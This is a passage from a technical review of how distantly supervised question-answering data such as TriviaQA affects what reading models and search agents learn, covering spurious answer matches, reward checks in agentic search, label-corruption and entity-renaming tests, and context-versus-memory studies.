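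The rates also don't show whether agents rely on spurious matches. An agent that takes an actress's name from a cast list has used the retrieved text, so the judge could well count its answer as grounded.

The SOAR agent retrieves passages for each query and separately writes down what the model remembers. It must then state which source it used, and it gets an extra reward if its answer agrees with that source. The fabrication rate fell to about 4%, and average exact match over seven test sets was 41.4%, against 37.2% for Search-R1. But by default, SOAR checks agreement by exact string matching, so a passage that merely mentions the answer should pass.

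Other systems reward the search itself. *QREF* (2026) checks whether the names needed for the current step of reasoning occur in the search results, applying the string rule to every step. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), R-Search gives a model the question and the evidence the agent kept, then rewards the agent based on the F1 score of the model's answer. This is closer to testing whether the evidence supports the answer, but like DistDR's check, it can pass bad evidence if the model answers correctly by guessing or from its training.

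*SmartSearch* (2026) uses a language model to score each search. The model's instructions require the results to contain the information the agent was looking for, and specify that "related entities alone is not enough". This should exclude the cast list, as long as the model doesn't count a list of actresses as showing who plays which role.

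## Tests of what trained models learned

Every document in TriviaQA's filtered version contains the answer string, so a model that copies its answer from the text can be right even when the document doesn't support that answer. Comparing scores on the full test set with scores on the verified subset, whose questions a person had answered correctly from the documents, helps to estimate how often this happens. The table shows both.

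| Reader | Text | EM, full | EM, verified | F1, full | F1, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues, neural baseline | Web | 40.7 | 49.5 | 47.1 | 55.8 |
| Clark and Gardner | Web | 66.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 83.7 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Wikipedia | 72.1 | 82.2 | 76.3 | 85.5 |

All three readers do better on the verified subset, by 9 to 14 points of exact match.

### Correct answers without evidence

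If *s* is the share of documents that support the answer, then

full score = *s* × (score on supporting documents) + (1 − *s*) × (score on the rest).

If 75.4% of web documents support their answers, as the annotator's results suggest, and Clark and Gardner's reader does as well on all of them as on the verified ones, those documents would contribute 0.754 × 80.0 = 60.3 points to its score. The other 6.1 points would have to come from the remaining 24.6% of documents, so the reader would be right on about a quarter of those. The same calculation gives 14% for the 2017 baseline and, using the Wikipedia figure of 79.7%, 32% for Cheng and colleagues' reader.

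A reader that answers correctly from such a document is either guessing or using prior knowledge. The sentence about the director of *The Guns of Navarone* doesn't support the answer, but the question asks for a film, so a reader can get it right by picking the only film title in the sentence. A reader built on BERT may also have learned the connection between the campaign and the film from BERT's training on Wikipedia.

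These estimates are rough because the verified subset is probably easier than supporting documents in general. It contains only questions that one person managed to answer, and truncating its documents removes the answer less often. Among its web documents, 90.0% still contain the answer in their first 800 words. The 2017 baseline was right on 49% of the documents that still contained the answer string after truncation. At that rate it would have scored 44.2 on the verified subset, so the lower rate of answer loss alone could explain 3.5 points of its 8.8-point gain.

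The Wikipedia figures suggest the same. The size of the verified subset implies that 89% of Wikipedia questions have support. If so, the supported questions alone would contribute 73.4 points to Cheng and colleagues' score, more than its total of 72.1. Sampling error could explain this, since the verified test set has only 584 questions, or the subset could be easier.

The share of documents sufficient to answer the question, 75.4%, is not a strict ceiling on accuracy, although Clark and Gardner took it to mean that their reader was approaching the upper bound for the task. A reader that answered correctly on every document that supports the answer and on a quarter of the others would score about 82%. The annotator may also have missed evidence in some documents. *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) reports an exact match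 of 82.8 on TriviaQA for a large version of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT. That test covered only questions whose answers are people, organisations or places, and nobody has measured how many of the passages in that test support the answer.

Guessing can also hide improvements in reading. Clark and Gardner compared several ways of training a reader on more than one paragraph. Shared normalisation, which puts the scores from different paragraphs on one scale, was clearly ahead on the verified subset, but on the full set it only tied with a method that joins the paragraphs into one text. They suggest that shared normalisation makes a reader better at finding clearly stated answers and worse at guessing the rest. If so, a reader loses points on the full set for some of the caution that a user would want.

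### Overconfidence from text that always contains an answer

Asked "Who was Warsz?", one reading model picked "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", a phrase of the right type from an irrelevant paragraph. The model had trained on SQuAD, where people marked the answers, so spurious matches can't explain the error. The likelier cause, which Clark and Gardner suspect, is that every training paragraph contained an answer.

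TriviaQA's filter gives the same guarantee for whole documents, and so does the common practice of training only on SearchQA snippets that contain the answer. A model trained on TriviaQA can learn this habit even from documents that support their answers.

Training only on paragraphs that contain the answer does most damage when the reader has to choose among many paragraphs. Clark and Gardner joined the SQuAD paragraphs from each article into one document and had the reader choose its most confident answer from a growing number of them. A reader trained only on answer paragraphs began to lose accuracy after two paragraphs. A reader trained with shared normalisation and some answerless paragraphs reached an F1 of 72.4 with 15 paragraphs, and its score did not fall when it was given more. When given the right paragraph, it scored 80.2, slightly below the first reader's 80.8.

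On TriviaQA's web documents, even the reader trained without these methods kept improving as it read more paragraphs of the same document. Its accuracy declined only on the unfiltered version, where it had to compare paragraphs from several documents. Clark and Gardner think accuracy fell more on SQuAD partly because its paragraphs are short. Their TriviaQA paragraphs are up to 400 words long, so the reader had seen a lot of irrelevant text in training.

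Some SQuAD questions, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", make no sense without their paragraph. Clark and Gardner judged that 10% of a sample of 500 questions were like this and that another 22.6% needed at least the article's title. Such questions limit any model's score on whole articles, but they can't explain why scores decline with one training method and not another, since both are tested on the same questions.

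It is harder to tell whether the remedy works because of the answerless paragraphs or the common scale. Joining the paragraphs in training and adding a "none" option each helped moderately, and both expose the reader to answerless text without fully establishing a common scale. Answerless text therefore seems to help by itself, and a common scale adds more.

### Corrupted labels, shuffled text and shortened questions

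Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained the same BERT reader on each of five datasets and measured the effect of damaging the training labels or the test questions and passages. Only TriviaQA, in its Wikipedia version, was built by distant supervision. People marked the answers in SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, NewsQA (questions about CNN articles) and QuAC (questions from a conversation about a Wikipedia article). The table gives the percentage of its original F1 that each reader kept after each change.

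| | TriviaQA | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | NewsQA | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average passage length, words | 746 | 120 | 96 | 709 | 395 |
| Original F1 | 58.7 | 75.6 | 73.5 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| 10% of training answers random | 78% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% of training answers random | 23% | 94% | 86% | 54% | 9% |
| Sentences of the passage shuffled | 66% | 93% | 88% | 80% | 97% |
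| Only the first half of the question | 78% | 48% | 84% | 73% | 76% |
| No question at all | 52% | 65% | 44% | 22% | 61% |
| Filler word added to the question | 96% | 92% | 92% | 91% | 94% |
| Question negated | 72% | 3% | 94% | 87% | 48% |

In the random-answer test, Sen and Saffari replaced the answer in some answerable training examples with another string of the same length from the passage, and scored only the answerable test questions. Changing a tenth of the labels lowered the TriviaQA reader's score by about a fifth. This would be expected if the labels were already noisy, since adding bad labels does more harm when many are already bad.

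Passage length may explain some of the difference, but not all of it. A random string is a more misleading target in a long text, and TriviaQA's passages are six times as long as SQuAD's. NewsQA's passages are nearly the same length as TriviaQA's, but people marked its answers. Its reader kept 90% of its score with a tenth of the labels random and 54% with half of them random, compared with 78% and 23% for TriviaQA. People also marked QuAC's answers, yet its reader was about as fragile as the TriviaQA one. QuAC's questions are hard to answer outside their conversation, so the common factor may be that both tasks were already difficult for the readers.

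Sen and Saffari's version of TriviaQA also contains unanswerable examples, probably because they shortened the articles and some lost the answer. The TriviaQA reader scored 58.7 on all questions and 46.8 on the answerable ones, which is possible only if at least 22% of the test examples are unanswerable. When Sen and Saffari corrupted the training labels, they did not change those of unanswerable examples. With half of the other labels random, "no answer" becomes the most dependable label, and a reader may learn to abstain. Abstaining would lower its score on answerable questions, but the drop would not be evidence about how it reads.

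The same point weakens the finding that the TriviaQA reader kept half of its score with no question. That reader scored 30.4, but one that always abstained would score at least 22. Sen and Saffari saw the effect in SQuAD, where the reader scored higher with no question than with only the question's first word, mainly because it did better on unanswerable questions.

The TriviaQA reader also did well when given only half of each question. But TriviaQA questions average 15 words, so half of one is about as long as a whole question in the other datasets and may still contain enough clues to find the answer.

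Shuffling the sentences hurt the TriviaQA reader most, cutting its score by a third. Sen and Saffari conclude from the results as a whole that the models don't rely on simple cues such as position, but that conclusion is safer for SQuAD than for TriviaQA. *Look at the First Sentence* (2020) reports that a BERT reader trained only on SQuAD examples whose answer lies in the first sentence reached an F1 of 37.5 on the ordinary development set, against 85.1 with the same number of randomly chosen examples. The TriviaQA reader could have learned a similar bias if Sen and Saffari's data marked the first match in each article, as Joshi and colleagues did for their baseline, because the training answers would then cluster near the start.

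Passage length may also explain the drop. Many TriviaQA questions need evidence from several sentences, and shuffling a long article can scatter those sentences too far apart for BERT, which saw at most 384 tokens at a time. The drop was also larger on NewsQA's long passages than on SQuAD's short ones. Separating the effects of position and length would require training the same reader on the same articles with the marked match chosen at random.

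The negation results have little to do with distant supervision. When Sen and Saffari turned questions into their opposites, the TriviaQA reader usually still gave the original answer, but the Natural Questions reader did so even more often. The SQuAD reader stopped giving the original answer, probably because it had learned to abstain when a question contained "n't". In SQuAD's training set, 85% of such questions are unanswerable.

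### Transfer to other datasets

A model that learns to read from distantly supervised data should also answer questions from other datasets. Talmor and Berant (2019), in *MultiQA*, trained BERT readers on 75,000 examples from each of several datasets and tested them on the others without further training. They used two versions of TriviaQA, one with its Wikipedia articles and one with Google snippets they collected. The table gives exact-match scores.

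| Training data | SearchQA | TriviaQA, snippets | TriviaQA, Wikipedia | SQuAD | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 52.2 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 23.3 | 12.7 |
| TriviaQA, snippets | 39.2 | 60.7 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 18.8 |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia | 27.8 | 48.4 | 50.1 | 35.5 | 19.4 |
| SQuAD | 8.4 | 37.8 | 33.4 | 78.0 | 31.8 |
| NewsQA | 10.1 | 37.6 | 28.4 | 60.4 | 46.0 |

Some readers transferred poorly between datasets, and a mismatch between the datasets explains this better than bad labels do. The readers trained on string-matched labels from SearchQA and TriviaQA did badly on SQuAD and NewsQA, whereas the NewsQA reader scored 60.4 on SQuAD. But the SQuAD reader did even worse on SearchQA, with 8.4, although people had marked its training answers.

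Question style is a large part of the mismatch. SearchQA and the snippet version of TriviaQA both pair trivia with Google snippets, and Talmor and Berant labelled both by string matching. Yet the reader trained on TriviaQA beat the one trained on SearchQA by 13 points on SQuAD. TriviaQA uses ordinary questions, as SQuAD does, while many of SearchQA's *Jeopardy!* clues are statements.

The type of text also matters. TriviaQA allows a cleaner test of this because Talmor and Berant could keep the questions the same and change only the passages. On Google snippets, a reader trained on snippets scored 60.7 and one trained on Wikipedia articles scored 48.4. On Wikipedia articles, the snippet-trained reader scored 43.3 and the Wikipedia-trained reader scored 50.1. Changing only the text therefore lowered scores by about 7 to 12 points. A reader trained on Google snippets, Bing snippets and Wikipedia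 articles together scored 67.7 on Google snippets and 54.7 on Wikipedia, which suggests that varied text improves a reader even when string matching supplies all the labels. However, this reader had three times as many examples, so variety may not be the only reason.

The position of the marked answer is unlikely to explain the differences. Talmor and Berant trained every BERT reader on the first occurrence of the answer in each chunk of text, even for SQuAD, where crowdworkers had marked the answer's position. Long texts still offer more chances for the first occurrence to be the wrong one.

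The distantly supervised readers did best on questions that resemble web searches. On one small set of real Google queries, the TriviaQA snippet reader scored 35.4, against 23.6 for the SQuAD reader and 30.8 for a reader trained on the set's own roughly 1,300 questions. The passages in that set are also web snippets, so the reader whose training resembled the test again had the advantage.

Talmor and Berant then trained each reader further on up to 15,000 examples from the target dataset. On SQuAD, starting from SearchQA gave 70.2 and starting from TriviaQA gave 69.9 or 71.0, depending on the version. A reader that started from BERT alone scored 70.1, so the earlier training made little difference. On NewsQA, the TriviaQA snippet reader scored 41.2, the same as the SQuAD reader and 3.3 points above BERT alone. A modest amount of clean data was therefore enough to undo any bad habits learned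 from the noisy labels.

### Replacing the names in a passage

Yan and colleagues tested more directly whether readers use the evidence around an answer. They replaced the name in the answer wherever it occurred in the passage, the question or the recorded answer, and left the rest unchanged. If a passage says that Jack Higgins wrote a novel, a reader that follows the text should still find the author when the name is changed. The replacements were names from other answers in the same test set, names from databases, and random strings of letters. In a hand check of 30 TriviaQA examples for each type of name, the substitutions were correct in 87% to 97% of cases. The table gives exact-match scores for BERT readers.

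| Names in the test passages | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SearchQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 64.4 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 73.4 |
| Other answers from the test set | 78.7 | 62.0 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 59.0 |
| Names from databases | 78.8 | 62.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| Random strings | 76.9 | 59.0 | 49.5 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

Using names from a database lowered the scores of readers trained on human-marked data by at most 5 points, and those of the two distantly supervised readers by 19 and 23 points. To explain the difference, Yan and colleagues argue that a reader can't learn to use evidence from passages that often lack it, so it learns associations with particular names, such as choosing "Jack Higgins" whenever a question asks for an author.

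Some of the drop may come from unfamiliar names, since most of the database names did not appear in the models' training data. Swapping names within the test set largely removes this confound, because those names are about as familiar as the originals. Scores still fell by 16 points on SearchQA and 14 on TriviaQA, compared with 2 to 3 on the other datasets. Unfamiliar names probably explain much of the further drop with random strings, which was much smaller for SpanBERT, a model pretrained to predict whole phrases.

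The comparison can't separate the effect of bad labels from other differences between the two groups. SearchQA and TriviaQA both ask trivia about well-known names, and in a fragmentary snippet the name itself may be the best clue. If a test passage doesn't support the answer, changing the name takes away the knowledge that made a correct guess possible, however the reader was trained. By the earlier estimate, Clark and Gardner's reader gains about 6 points from correct answers without evidence, so this could explain part of the 14-point fall but probably not all of it. A trivia dataset with hand-checked passages would allow a fairer test.

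### Context and memory in recent language models

A language model that writes its own answer doesn't need to find it in the passage, so training on passages that don't support the answer might teach it to ignore them and answer from memory.

Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Detrimental Contexts in Open-Domain Question Answering*, studied trained versions of FiD, an older reader that generates an answer from many retrieved passages. They gave it a passage that people had marked as evidence for a Natural Questions question, then added others. Adding one randomly chosen passage changed 0.75% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Adding one that shared many words with the question but lacked the answer changed 8.3%, and adding four such passages changed 15.9%. The reader had learned to ignore passages on other subjects much better than passages on the right subject that lacked the evidence.

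On TriviaQA, Oh and Thorne added 100 retrieved passages one at a time and noted where a correct answer turned wrong. Removing the passages that caused this, and those that followed while the answer stayed wrong, raised exact match from 72.3 to 77.6. This is the gain from a perfect filter, because choosing which passages to remove required knowing the answer. It also overstates the harm the passages did, since in 100 Natural Questions cases they checked, 51 of the answers marked wrong were acceptable. A classifier trained to tell harmful passages from helpful ones was right about 75% of the time, no better than calling every passage helpful.

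Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, come closest to testing how irrelevant passages affect training. They trained Qwen3 language models of five sizes on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Each question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all were from the question's field. The models trained with more on-topic documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but they did worse with no documents and were more easily misled by documents supporting a wrong answer. Models trained with irrelevant text therefore relied more on what they already knew.

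Uzunoglu and colleagues' result may not carry over to spurious matches, because their irrelevant documents came from other fields. A TriviaQA page that doesn't support the answer is usually about the right subject and always contains the answer, so a model can lower its training loss by copying from it. Training is therefore less likely to teach the model to ignore its context. The model may instead learn to answer from a page whether or not the page supports the answer, as the overconfident SQuAD readers did.

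Training questions that a model can already answer may also weaken its use of context. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Goyal and colleagues, who found that such examples reinforce what the model remembers. This could affect TriviaQA, since the model that the Search-R1 team trained without a search engine could answer over half of its questions. The problem can arise even when the passage supports the answer, because the model can answer correctly without using the passage. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* proposes adding training examples in which the passage contradicts the model's memory.

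Ordinary training for chat assistants may have a similar effect. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in three common training sets depend on text the user supplies, and suggests that models learn to give that text less weight. A model that gives a passage too little weight may therefore have learned this before any training on question answering.

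The most recent test, *MemoReason* (2026), compares questions about real documents with matching questions about fictitious ones, which models can't answer from memory. When the document lacked the evidence needed to answer, models were slightly more likely to answer anyway if the facts were real, but the difference was not statistically significant.
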